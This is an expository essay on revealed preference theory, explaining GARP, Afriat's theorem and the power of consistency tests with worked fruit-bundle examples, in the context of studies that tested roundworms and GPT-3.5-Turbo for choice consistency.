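# Does satisfying revealed-preference axioms show that an agent has preferences?

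## The question, and the argument from consistent choices to preferences

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that studies what a person's choices alone show about their preferences. Its main tool is a consistency check. An economist records what someone picks at various prices, then looks for contradictions among the picks using a condition called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Afriat's theorem shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function, which scores the options from worse to better, could have produced them. Economists devised the check for human shoppers and have run it on grocery purchases, laboratory volunteers and children. Because it needs only choices from the chooser, it works just as well on choosers that are not human. Applying it to them raises the question of whether a chooser that passes has preferences and one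 that fails lacks them. Economists studying shoppers could mostly leave that question alone.

Two studies from 2023 raise the question for a worm and a language model. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic roundworm with 302 neurons, two kinds of bacteria at varying concentrations. They found no violation of GARP in the worms' average choices. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model then behind ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at changing prices. The researchers did 100 runs for each of four kinds of choice (about risk, payment now or later, sharing money with a stranger, and food), and between 81 and 95 of each hundred contained no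 violation. On average, the model was more consistent than people who faced the same problems.

Katzen and colleagues write that the worms behave as if they were maximizing something, and add that passing the test neither requires reasoning nor proves it. Chen and colleagues likewise write that language models can act "as if they are rational decision makers". An *as-if maximizer* is a chooser whose choices match the maximizing of some utility function, whatever process produced them. A pass is good evidence of an as-if maximizer if the test is demanding enough. Whether an as-if maximizer also has preferences is a further question, though the step from one to the other can look short. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, which reports an experiment in which women chose among combinations of cookies and milk, argues that one may describe a chooser who obeys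 GARP as pursuing a stable goal, and that further analysis can then find out what the chooser is trying to maximize, "consciously or not".

### Bundles, budgets and rankings

A *bundle* is a combination of quantities of goods, such as 2 apples and 6 oranges. A *budget set* is all the bundles a chooser can afford at given prices and income. Suppose apples cost $1, oranges cost $2 and a shopper has $8. The budget set then contains 8 apples and no oranges, 4 oranges and no apples, 4 apples and 2 oranges, and every other bundle that costs $8 or less. On a graph of apples against oranges, the bundles that cost exactly $8 form a straight line, the budget line, and a shopper moving along it gives up two apples for each extra orange. Swapping the two prices tilts the line, so some bundles become unaffordable and others become affordable.

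Prices need not be in money. For the worms, the price of a food was the number of swallows needed to get a given amount of it, so the experimenters could double the price by halving the density of the bacteria. The test requires only that having more of one thing means having less of another, at a rate the experimenter knows and can vary.

A *utility function* gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. The eighteenth-century English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean a physical measure of pain and pleasure that one could in principle calculate (Blume and Easley, *Rationality*, 2007). Economists began to build their theory of value on utility maximization in the 1870s, but did not agree until the 1930s that only the order of the numbers mattered for explaining what people buy.

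For example, suppose a shopper's utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges. With $8 and the prices above, the best affordable bundle is 4 apples and 2 oranges, which scores 8, while 2 apples and 3 oranges scores only 6. If every score were multiplied by a thousand, or squared, the order of the bundles would stay the same and the shopper would buy the same fruit. The scores therefore represent only the order of the bundles, not an amount of anything. In modern economics, a utility function is a convenient way to write down a ranking, and to maximize utility is to pick, from each budget set, a bundle that ranks at least as high as every other affordable one.

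A fixed ranking rules out some combinations of purchases. Suppose the shopper, at the prices above, spends $8 on 2 apples and 3 oranges. The next day apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and the shopper spends $8 on 3 apples and 2 oranges. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost $7, leaving a dollar for another apple on the first day or another orange on the second. If more fruit is better than less, the first purchase implies that the shopper ranks 2 apples and 3 oranges above 3 apples and 2 oranges, and the second implies the reverse. No single ranking can account for both. (If more need not be better, any purchases fit some ranking, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles may buy any of them.) The test checks for such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of several choices.

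### How a theory of demand became a test

Even after economists had reduced utility to a ranking, the ranking was still in the consumer's head. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands describes the history of consumer theory as a series of attempts to get closer to what economists can observe, first by replacing felt pleasure with rankings, then by replacing rankings with choices. Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, took the second step in 1938.

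Samuelson objected that the ranking theory's reasoning was circular. The theory assumed that the more apples and the fewer oranges people have, the more extra apples it takes to make up for losing one more orange. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe this, except that it leads to the kind of market demand that economists find plausible. If that was the only reason, the theory might as well begin with demand. He proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and replacing them with one condition on purchases, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. A consumer who buys bundle x when they could have afforded bundle y reveals x to be preferred to y. The axiom requires that the same consumer never reveal y to be preferred to x at other prices. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, credit Samuelson with recovering from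 this axiom alone almost every restriction on demand that the ranking theory had derived from utility.

The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so a consumer can obey it while choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. According to Peters and Wakker (1996), Jean Ville in 1946 and Hendrik Houthakker in 1950 closed this gap by showing that a preference relation can account for a consumer's demand if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle of any length. With only two goods, the weak axiom is enough. This matters here because the worms and the chatbot both chose between two goods.

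Samuelson welcomed Houthakker's proof. In 1950 he wrote that it completed the programme he had begun in 1938, and by 1953 he regarded the choice between his theory and the ranking theory as one of convenience (*Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*). The young Samuelson may not have been the behaviourist out to abolish utility that he is usually taken for. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati 2019) argues that he already advocated utility as ranking from about the middle of 1938. Whatever he intended, an economist who distrusts talk of minds can use the equivalence of the two theories to replace preferences with purchases, while a researcher who has seen only purchases can use it to infer preferences. Anyone who credits a worm with preferences because its choices satisfy the axioms is making the second use of the equivalence, which is nearly the reverse of what the 1938 paper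 set out to do.

These results did not yet provide a practical test. Houthakker's result concerns a complete demand function, a rule that gives the consumer's purchase at every possible price and income, but researchers observe only a finite list of purchases. In *Preference Scales and Expenditure Systems* (1962), Sydney Afriat stated the hypothesis at stake, that a preference order selects a best bundle on every budget. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which he circulated in 1964 and published in 1967, he gave a way to test whether a finite list of purchases fits that hypothesis.

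Afriat's paper was hard to read, and Alan Isaac, in lecture notes for economics students, gives most of the credit for the method's spread to a 1982 article by Hal Varian. Varian's article put the condition in the form now standard, GARP: if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain of choices, then the chooser never picked y when x cost strictly less. The method is attractive because it assumes very little. Older statistical work on demand began by choosing a formula for the utility function, and some formulas guarantee that the estimates will be consistent with maximization, whatever the data. Afriat and Varian's method doesn't specify a formula, and purchases pass if they fit at least one ranking in which more is better.

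### From a pass to a preference

Whether satisfying the axioms shows that an agent has preferences depends partly on what a preference is, and there are three accounts of it. On the *behavioural account*, having a preference means showing a certain pattern in one's choices. On the *dispositional account*, a preference is a state that disposes its bearer to choose in certain ways. Many kinds of system could have such a state, whether they are made of neurons or software. On the *mental account*, a preference is an evaluative attitude that, together with beliefs, causes and explains choices. Blume and Easley observe that many economists praise the behavioural account in their textbooks but then explain markets by what traders want and believe.

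The inference from a pass to a preference usually takes up a sentence or less. Written out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. With the options described in a certain way, the choices satisfy GARP.
2. So some utility function exists that all of the choices maximize.
3. A chooser with no ordering of the options would probably have failed, so the pass is evidence of a real regularity.
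4. The regularity belongs to a single chooser.
5. A regularity of this kind is a preference ordering, or is best explained by one.

Therefore, the chooser has preferences.

Rejecting a premise removes the reason the test was supposed to give for thinking that the chooser has preferences, but it does not show that the chooser lacks them. A dog that has never taken part in an economics experiment may still prefer meat to biscuits.

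Premise 1 describes what happened, but it depends on how the experimenter defined and worded the options, and the chooser might fail the test if the same problem were worded differently. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 by Afriat's theorem, but the existence of a function that fits the choices doesn't show that the chooser consults it. Premise 3 depends on how hard the test is, since random choices usually pass some lenient tests. Premise 4 is in doubt whenever the data pool the choices of several individuals, as in an average over many worms or a family's weekly shopping. The three accounts bear on premise 5, and so do rival explanations, since a simple habit or a fixed rule might produce choices just as orderly as those of someone who cares what they get.

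## What GARP requires and what Afriat's theorem proves

The argument's first premise is that the choices satisfy GARP, and its second is that some utility function therefore fits them all. Afriat's theorem justifies the step from the first to the second. An example with a few purchases shows how the theorem works and how much the utility functions that fit the same choices can differ.

### GARP in symbols

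On each numbered occasion t, a chooser faces prices pₜ and buys a bundle of goods xₜ. The cost of a bundle y at those prices, written pₜ·y, is the sum of each quantity times its price. If apples cost $2 and oranges $1, the prices are (2, 1), and the bundle (4, 2), meaning 4 apples and 2 oranges, costs 2×4 + 1×2 = 10 dollars. The chooser's budget on occasion t is whatever they spent, pₜ·xₜ.

The bundle xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to y if y cost no more than xₜ on occasion t (pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ). The preference is *strict* if y cost less (pₜ·y < pₜ·xₜ). If the two cost the same, the purchase implies only that the chooser ranks xₜ at least as high as y. If y cost less, the chooser could have bought y and something extra, so xₜ ranks above y, provided that more is better. The bundle xₜ is *indirectly revealed preferred* to y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to y through one or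 more other purchases.

GARP forbids buying a bundle when one revealed preferred to it was strictly cheaper. In symbols, for every pair of purchases:

If xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or indirectly, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

Suppose a chooser takes (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), spending $10 each time. In each case the other bundle would have cost only $8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The $2 difference is a fifth of the budget, so the efficiency index (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1 for how close choices come to satisfying GARP, is 0.8 for this pair.

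GARP allows ties, but Samuelson's weak axiom and Houthakker's condition against cycles of any length, usually called the *strong axiom*, do not. Suppose a chooser facing prices (2, 1) buys (4, 2) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday. Both bundles cost $10, so each was affordable when the chooser took the other, and the purchases violate both axioms. They satisfy GARP because neither bundle was cheaper, and someone indifferent between the two could reasonably take either. GARP is the test for choosers who may have several best bundles in a budget set, while Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe the strong axiom as the test for choosers who have a single best bundle in every budget set.

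The longer cycles that the weak axiom misses need at least three goods. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, reproduce an example in which a chooser buys (4, 1, 1) at prices (4, 1, 5), then (1, 4, 1) at prices (5, 4, 1), then (1, 1, 4) at prices (1, 5, 4). Each purchase costs 22. On the first occasion the second bundle would have cost 13 and the third 25, so the chooser reveals a strict preference for the first bundle over the second and nothing about the third. In the same way, the other two occasions reveal a strict preference for the second bundle over the third and for the third over the first. No two purchases contradict each other, but the three together violate GARP, and no ranking fits them. De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, point out that choices can satisfy either the weak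 axiom or GARP and violate the other.

Aguiar and colleagues study a version of the weak axiom that, like GARP, allows ties. They prove that choices satisfying it fit a function that compares bundles two at a time and is positive when the first is better, even if the comparisons form a cycle. They picture such a chooser as several selves who vote on each pair. This chooser can answer every "this or that?" question consistently without having a ranking, so GARP requires more than settled opinions about pairs.

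### The theorem and a worked example

A list of choices is *rationalizable* if some utility function exists that every choice maximizes. Afriat's theorem concerns any finite list of purchases at positive prices. In the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, four statements are equivalent, so that if one is true of the list, all are:

1. The choices maximize some ranking that is *locally non-satiated*, meaning that close to every bundle there is a better one.
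2. The choices satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one of each for every occasion, with every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all occasions s and t.
4. The choices maximize a utility function that is strictly increasing (more of any good raises the score), continuous (the score never jumps) and concave (a bundle halfway between two others scores at least the average of their scores).

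In the inequalities of statement 3, pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ at the prices of occasion t. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that uₜ can be read as the utility the chooser reached on that occasion and λₜ as the extra utility that one more dollar would have brought. Each inequality then sets an upper limit on the utility of xₛ. If xₛ would have cost $4 more than xₜ, its utility can exceed uₜ by at most 4λₜ, and if it would have cost $2 less, its utility must be at least 2λₜ below uₜ.

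The inequalities have no solution for the purchases that violated GARP. On each occasion, the other bundle would have cost $2 less than the one bought, so the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both multipliers are positive.

Suppose a chooser buys bundle (2, 6) at prices (2, 1), bundle (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and bundle (3, 3) at prices (1, 1). The table gives the cost of each bundle at each set of prices.

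| Prices (apple, orange) | Bundle bought | Cost of (2, 6) | Cost of (6, 2) | Cost of (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 6) | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| (1, 2) | (6, 2) | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 8 | 8 | 6 |

On each of the first two occasions, the chooser spent $10 when (3, 3) would have cost $9, so the chosen bundles, (2, 6) and (6, 2), are both strictly revealed preferred to (3, 3). On the third occasion, neither of those bundles was within the $6 budget, so (3, 3) is not revealed preferred to either of them. There is therefore no cycle, and the choices satisfy GARP.

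By the theorem, the inequalities must then have a solution. One solution gives (2, 6) and (6, 2) a utility of 0, (3, 3) a utility of −1, and all three occasions a multiplier of 1. The inequality that limits the utility of (3, 3) from the first occasion is −1 ≤ 0 + (9 − 10), which holds with equality. The one that limits the utility of (2, 6) from the third is 0 ≤ −1 + (8 − 6), which also holds, as do the other four.

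These six numbers are all that is needed to build a utility function. Each occasion supplies a formula, the right-hand side of its inequality with an arbitrary bundle of a apples and b oranges in place of xₛ. The formulas are 2a + b − 10, a + 2b − 10 and a + b − 7, and the utility of a bundle is the lowest of the three:

U(a, b) = min(2a + b − 10, a + 2b − 10, a + b − 7)

The three formulas give 0, 4 and 1 at (2, 6), so U is 0. They give 4, 0 and 1 at (6, 2), so U is again 0, and all three give −1 at (3, 3), so U is −1. Each choice has the highest U its budget allowed. Any bundle costing at most $10 at prices (2, 1) has 2a + b ≤ 10, so the first formula is at most 0 and U cannot exceed its value at (2, 6). The same argument with the second formula applies to (6, 2). Any bundle costing at most $6 at prices (1, 1) makes the third formula at most −1, so U cannot exceed its value at (3, 3).

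### Other functions that fit the same choices

U is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and nothing suggests that anybody's tastes have this shape. The smooth function aʳ + bʳ, with r = 1 − ln 2/ln 3 (about 0.369), fits the same three purchases exactly. A chooser who maximizes it divides spending so that an extra dollar would add as much to the function's value if spent on apples as on oranges. When apples cost twice as much as oranges, this happens at an orange-to-apple ratio of 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − r), which is 3 for this r, so the best bundle at prices (2, 1) is (2, 6). At prices (1, 2) it is (6, 2), and at equal prices it has as many apples as oranges, which for $6 is (3, 3).

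Both functions fit everything the chooser did, but they rank many other bundles differently. U scores 10 oranges and no apples at 0 and 3 of each at −1, while the smooth function scores them at about 2.3 and 3. The functions also predict different purchases. If the price of an apple rose to $3 and oranges stayed at $1, a chooser with $10 who maximizes U would spend it all on oranges, while one who maximizes the smooth function would buy a little over one apple and about six and a half oranges, assuming the fruit is divisible. A further purchase could rule out one of the functions, but infinitely many others would still fit.

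Someone could also make the three purchases without scoring anything, by buying three times as many of the cheaper fruit as of the more expensive one, and equal numbers when the prices are the same. Afriat's theorem applies equally to this person and to someone who weighs apples against oranges, so it neither shows that the chooser has a utility function nor identifies that function.

Some comparisons hold under every utility function that fits the data. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) set out to test the data and to recover the underlying preferences from them, but only what the choices imply can be recovered. In *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) show that one purchased bundle is revealed preferred to another if and only if every locally non-satiated utility function that fits the data ranks it at least as high. In the example,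 every such function puts (2, 6) and (6, 2) above (3, 3). The data don't determine how (2, 6) compares with (6, 2). With all multipliers still 1, utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for the three purchases satisfy the inequalities and put (2, 6) ahead, while utilities of 0, 1 and −1 also satisfy them and put (6, 2) ahead.

More data usually narrow the range of utility functions that fit, but even unlimited data need not settle every comparison when more is not always better. De Pascale and Pegon give a one-dimensional example, which can be illustrated with room temperature. Suppose someone's ideal is 20 degrees, so they pick the warmest option when all the options are below 20 and the coolest when all are above. However many such choices we observe, we can't tell whether they prefer 18 degrees or 23. De Pascale and Pegon remark that, despite the word "revealed", the utility function is "neither unique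 nor canonically determined" by the data.

GARP is both necessary and sufficient for a list of choices to be consistent with utility maximization, so if a list satisfies it, no other test of that list could find a conflict. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this property to score language models' answers without needing correct answers to compare them with. He stresses that the score does not identify which objective a model's choices fit, so a model could be perfectly coherent in pursuing something terrible.

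### Why more has to be better

A utility function that gives every bundle the same score fits even the pair of purchases above that violated GARP, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles may buy any of them. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) make the same point about choices of any kind in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Without some further restriction on the ranking, there is nothing to test because any choices fit total indifference.

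Afriat's theorem adds the restriction that more is better, or the weaker one that the ranking is locally non-satiated, meaning that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. Local non-satiation is enough to make a strictly cheaper bundle strictly worse than the one bought. If y cost less than the purchase, so did every bundle sufficiently close to y. One of those is better than y, and the purchase is at least as good as that one because the chooser could have bought it instead, so the purchase ranks above y. Local non-satiation also excludes a constant utility function, which ranks all bundles equally.

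GARP therefore tests jointly whether one ranking lies behind all the choices and whether the chooser always has a use for a little more of something. A person with a stable ranking can fail it. Suppose someone's ideal is 2 apples and 2 oranges, they like other bundles less the further they are from it (measured in a straight line on the graph), and the rules of an experiment require them to spend their whole budget. With $11 at prices (2, 1), the nearest they can get is (4, 3), and at prices (1, 2) it is (3, 4). Each bundle would have cost only $10 at the prices where the other was chosen, so the choices violate GARP. The test wrongly counts each cheaper bundle as one that the chooser could have had and didn't want. The chooser was not free to take it, and for someone already past their ideal, a cheaper bundle may well be an improvement.

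*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) contains a version of Afriat's theorem for such choosers, with an application to survey design. Its form of GARP allows the numbers that serve as prices to be negative. The example suggests why. The person's best bundle among those costing $11 *or more* at prices (2, 1) is (4, 3), so buying it doesn't show how they rank it against cheaper bundles. Since (3, 4) is cheaper, the contradiction disappears. Researchers who use the ordinary test have to be confident that nobody reaches their ideal within the budget, so they usually offer goods, such as money, that people rarely have enough of.

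### How the proof goes, and how a computer runs the test

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a strictly increasing utility function fits the choices, but the choices contain a cycle with a strict step. Then the first bundle scores at least as high as the second, the second at least as high as the third, and so on around the cycle back to the first. Because one step is strict, the first bundle would have to score higher than itself, which is impossible.

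The construction in the example turns the inequalities into a utility function, which assigns each bundle the lowest value that any of the formulas gives it. Within the budget for occasion t, that occasion's formula never exceeds uₜ, so the utility function can't either. The inequalities ensure that every other formula is at least uₜ at the bundle the chooser bought. That bundle therefore has utility exactly uₜ, and no affordable bundle has more.

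The remaining step, and the hard one, is to show that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. Dziewulski and colleagues give a recipe that sets the numbers one level at a time. The top level consists of the purchases with no other purchase strictly above them, here (2, 6) and (6, 2). They receive a utility of 0 and a multiplier of 1. A purchase on the next level down receives the highest utility, up to 0, allowed by the inequalities for the levels above. When each of the top bundles was bought, (3, 3) would have cost $1 less, so its utility is −1. Its multiplier λ must then be large enough for the top bundles to satisfy their own inequalities. Each would have cost $2 more when (3, 3) was bought, so 0 ≤ −1 + 2λ, and λ must be at least one half. The recipe never uses a multiplier below 1, so λ is 1. These are the numbers in the worked example.

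The recipe needs GARP only for purchases on the same level. If one of them had been strictly cheaper when the chooser bought the other, then either no chain leads back from the cheaper one, so it belongs on a lower level, or a chain does lead back, and the two form a cycle that GARP forbids. Other proofs use linear programming, the mathematics of optimizing under linear constraints, to show that if the inequalities have no solution, there must be a forbidden cycle.

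A computer can test purchase data for GARP without finding the utilities. It starts with a square table that has a row and a column for every purchase, and marks a cell if the column's bundle was affordable when the chooser bought the row's. Warshall's algorithm, which Varian adapted for this purpose, then adds the indirect comparisons. It takes each purchase k in turn and, wherever the table has marks from i to k and from k to j, adds a mark from i to j. After the last k, a mark means that the row's bundle is revealed preferred to the column's, directly or indirectly. Finally, the computer looks for a marked pair in which the row's bundle was strictly cheaper than the column's when the chooser bought the column's. Any such pair violates GARP. For N purchases, the work grows with the cube of N (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*,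 2025). The 25 choices in one run of the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment need about 15,600 elementary steps, which a computer completes in an instant.

A researcher who also wants the utilities can solve Afriat's inequalities by linear programming. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a simpler system with one number per purchase, Vₜ. It requires only that Vₜ be at least Vₛ when xₛ was affordable on occasion t, and greater than Vₛ when xₛ was strictly cheaper. This system has a solution exactly when Afriat's does, which confirms that the test concerns only how the purchases are ranked. The multipliers in Afriat's system help to build a concave utility function, but they don't make the test harder to pass.

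### What straight budget lines cannot reveal

Statement 1 of the theorem requires only a locally non-satiated ranking, however irregular, while statement 4 gives a function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. The function has these properties because it is constructed as the minimum of finitely many increasing linear functions. Requiring them rules out no additional data, because a finite list of purchases from straight budget lines can never show that they are missing.

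A concave utility function implies a taste for mixtures, so half of one bundle combined with half of another is at least as good as the worse of the two. Suppose someone dislikes mixtures and gets utility a² + b² from a apples and b oranges. With $10 at prices (2, 1) they buy 10 oranges, with $10 at prices (1, 2) they buy 10 apples, and with $6 at prices (1, 1) they buy 6 of one or the other. Someone who doesn't care about the mix, with utility a + b, could make the same purchases. A person who dislikes mixtures never buys one from a straight budget line, so the data don't show how low they would rank one. A researcher who builds a concave function from someone's choices therefore can't conclude that the person likes variety, because Afriat's method produces a concave function from any data that satisfy GARP.

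When budget lines are curved, choices can satisfy GARP even though nobody with a taste for mixtures would make them. Suppose a chooser may take any bundle with a² + b² ≤ 36, and takes (6, 0) once and (0, 6) once. GARP allows this, because the two may be tied. But (4, 4) was available both times, and it is better than (3, 3) because more is better, so both purchases rank above (3, 3). Someone with a taste for mixtures would rank (3, 3), the equal mixture of the two purchases, at least as high as the worse of them. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, provide a general test for such a taste. They also show that GARP is enough to ensure that choices fit it whenever the bundles outside the budget form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. Straight budget lines and bulk discounts meet this condition, but prices that rise with the quantity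 bought generally do not.

An infinite list of purchases can expose a lack of continuity too. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Philip Reny. A chooser buys (1, 0) at prices (1, 1), and then, at prices (1, 2), buys (3/t, 1 − 2/t) for t = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each later purchase costs more than any earlier one would have at the same prices, so utility must keep rising from that of (1, 0). The bundles approach (0, 1), which was affordable when the chooser bought (1, 0) and so can have no higher utility. Utility therefore rises along the sequence and drops at its limit, which is impossible for a continuous function. The purchases nevertheless satisfy GARP. Reny proved in 2015 that GARP still guarantees an increasing utility function for infinite data, though not necessarily a continuous or concave one. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) also notes that a function with a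 taste for mixtures can generate infinite data sets that no concave function fits. Real experiments are finite, so these cases affect only how much to read into the shape of the fitted function.

### Whole units and other kinds of choice

A chooser with preferences can violate GARP when goods are indivisible, and this problem does arise in practice. Suppose fruit comes only in whole pieces, and a chooser buys one apple when apples cost $3 and oranges cost $2, then one orange when those prices are reversed. Each time they spent $3 when the other fruit cost $2, which violates GARP. But a chooser who cares only about the number of pieces, with utility a + b for a apples and b oranges, could do exactly this. On either occasion $3 could buy at most one piece, and the dollar saved by choosing the cheaper fruit would have bought nothing. A strictly cheaper bundle need not be strictly worse than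 the chosen one when there is nothing to spend the difference on.

According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Matthew Polisson and John Quah showed in 2013 that the inference is safe again if the chooser can spend the difference on at least one divisible good, even one that the researcher doesn't observe. A shopper who can keep the change for later meets this condition, but someone who must spend tokens on whole items and forfeits any leftovers does not. A few small violations by the second person are therefore weak evidence against utility maximization.

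The options need not be bundles of goods. Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli showed in 2009 that GARP still characterizes utility maximization when prices vary with quantity, though the utility function is no longer guaranteed to be concave. Nishimura and colleagues go further and replace "more is better" with any ordering the researcher assumes every chooser respects. For gambles, a natural ordering is *stochastic dominance*, by which one gamble beats another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay more than that amount, and for some amounts it is more likely to.

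Whether a purchase passes the test can depend on the ordering used. Let a fair coin decide between two payoffs, so that (1, 0) means $1 on heads and nothing on tails, and let the prices of a dollar on heads and a dollar on tails be (2, 1). Someone who buys (1, 0) could have bought (0, 2) for the same amount and had an equal chance of winning twice as much. The purchase satisfies GARP, as any single purchase does, and a utility function that gives far more weight to heads than to tails would fit it. It fails the version of GARP built on stochastic dominance, because the buyer could have afforded a gamble that stochastically dominates it. Passing the ordinary test therefore doesn't show that someone treats equally likely payoffs alike.

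Marcel Richter proved an older theorem in 1966 that covers choices from arbitrary menus, such as dishes or public policies. It assumes that the researcher knows every option the chooser finds acceptable in each menu, and it requires a ranking that puts exactly those options at the top. Any rejected option then counts as strictly worse, so indifference between everything no longer fits the data, and the test does not need to assume that more is better. Nishimura and colleagues regard this stricter standard as appropriate when there is good reason to think that the unchosen options are worse. A record of a single pick from each menu seldom provides such a reason, since the chooser may have liked an unchosen option just as much.

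## When a test is too easy to fail

Choices that satisfy GARP are evidence of a ranking only if a chooser without a ranking would probably have violated GARP. This is the third premise of the argument from consistent choices to preferences. Some data cannot violate GARP at all. A violation requires at least two purchases, so anyone who buys only once satisfies GARP, whatever they buy.

A long list of purchases can be just as uninformative. Suppose apples cost $2 and oranges $1 in two successive weeks, and a shopper spends $10 in the first week and $12 in the second. They could have bought the first week's bundle in the second week, so the second purchase is revealed preferred to the first. The first can't be revealed preferred to the second, because the shopper couldn't afford any $12 bundle in the first week. The same holds if prices change in the second week, as long as the new budget line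 lies entirely outside the old one. If the lines for a hundred weeks never cross, every comparison runs from a larger budget to a smaller one, so the comparisons can't form a cycle.

In 1982 Varian tested annual figures for aggregate US consumption and found that they satisfied GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) repeats other economists' warning that in annual data incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable, so the budget lines seldom cross. To the extent that the lines didn't cross in Varian's data, Americans would have passed the test whatever they had bought.

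### What a random chooser would score

The usual way to measure how easy a test is to pass is to consider choosers who have no ranking and pick a point at random from each budget line, with every point equally likely. The *random benchmark* is the share of these choosers who pass. The *power* of a test is the probability that a chooser who does not maximize anything fails it. If that chooser picks at random in this way, the power is one minus the random benchmark.

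The two budget lines from the last section, $10 at prices (2, 1) and $10 at prices (1, 2), cross at 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ oranges. On the first line a chooser can buy between 0 and 5 apples, and the bundle is affordable at the second prices only if it contains at least 3⅓ apples, which is true for a third of the line. By symmetry, a third of the second line is affordable at the first prices. A violation requires each bundle to be affordable at the other's prices. A random chooser picks the two bundles independently, so the probability of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chooser passes the test with probability 8/9.

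Adding a third budget, $6 at prices (1, 1), makes the test harder. The first purchase can now fall into one of three ranges.

| Apples bought with $10 at prices (2, 1) | Probability | Affordable with $10 at (1, 2)? | Affordable with $6 at (1, 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 3⅓ | 2/3 | no | no |
| from 3⅓ to 4 | 2/15 | yes | no |
| more than 4 | 1/5 | yes | yes |

The same probabilities hold for the second purchase, with oranges in place of apples. A bundle on the $6 line was affordable on the first occasion if it has at most 4 apples, and on the second if it has at most 4 oranges. Each of these conditions holds with probability 2/3. With two goods, it is enough to look for pairs of purchases that contradict each other.

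- With probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 20/45, neither of the first two purchases was affordable on any other occasion, and the chooser passes.
- With probability 2 × 2/3 × 2/15 = 8/45, one of them was affordable nowhere else and the other falls in the middle range. The chooser passes again.
- With probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 12/45, one was affordable nowhere else and the other was affordable on the $6 budget. The chooser then passes only if the $6 purchase was too expensive on the occasion of that other purchase, which happens one time in three. This adds 4/45.
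- Otherwise each of the first two purchases was affordable when the chooser made the other, and the chooser fails.

The total is 32/45, so a random chooser passes about 71% of the time. In the last section, we built a utility function for a chooser who bought (2, 6), (6, 2) and (3, 3) on these budgets, but we could do the same for any random chooser who passes. A maximizer always passes, so a maximizer is about 1.4 times (45/32) as likely to pass as a random chooser. An observer who at first thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of a maximizer from 50% to 58% after seeing a pass.

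The calculation is simpler for choices between pairs of options. Suppose someone is given a list of dishes and must say which one they prefer in every possible pair. Their answers are consistent if they are *transitive*, meaning that if the person picks A over B and B over C, they also pick A over C. Three dishes form three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers. Two of these are circular, and the other six are transitive. Someone answering by coin toss will therefore give consistent answers three times in four.

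With n dishes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of answers. Transitive patterns correspond one-to-one with strict rankings of the dishes, so n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of the patterns are transitive. With five dishes, that is 120 out of 1,024, or about 12%. With ten dishes and 45 questions, someone who answers by tossing a coin will be consistent about once in ten million attempts. An experimenter can therefore make a test of pairwise choices as demanding as they like by adding a few options.

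### Becker's consumer and Bronars's calculation

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker introduced the consumer who picks at random from the budget line, while discussing rational choice as an explanation of demand. He showed that the theory's main prediction, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, depends little on anyone choosing rationally. If consumers split $10 at random between apples and oranges, they buy 2.5 apples on average when apples cost $2 and 5 when apples cost $1. Demand falls as the price rises because a higher price shortens the budget line, even if consumers don't respond to the price.

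The average demand of many random choosers looks perfectly rational. Peck (2006) shows that it coincides with the demand of a consumer who always spends a fixed fraction of the budget on each good, as someone maximizing a standard kind of utility function would. In Becker's case the fraction is one half, as it is for the shopper whose utility was apples multiplied by oranges. Each of Becker's consumers would fail a demanding test, but the average of enough of them is certain to pass it, because averaging removes the inconsistency from the data.

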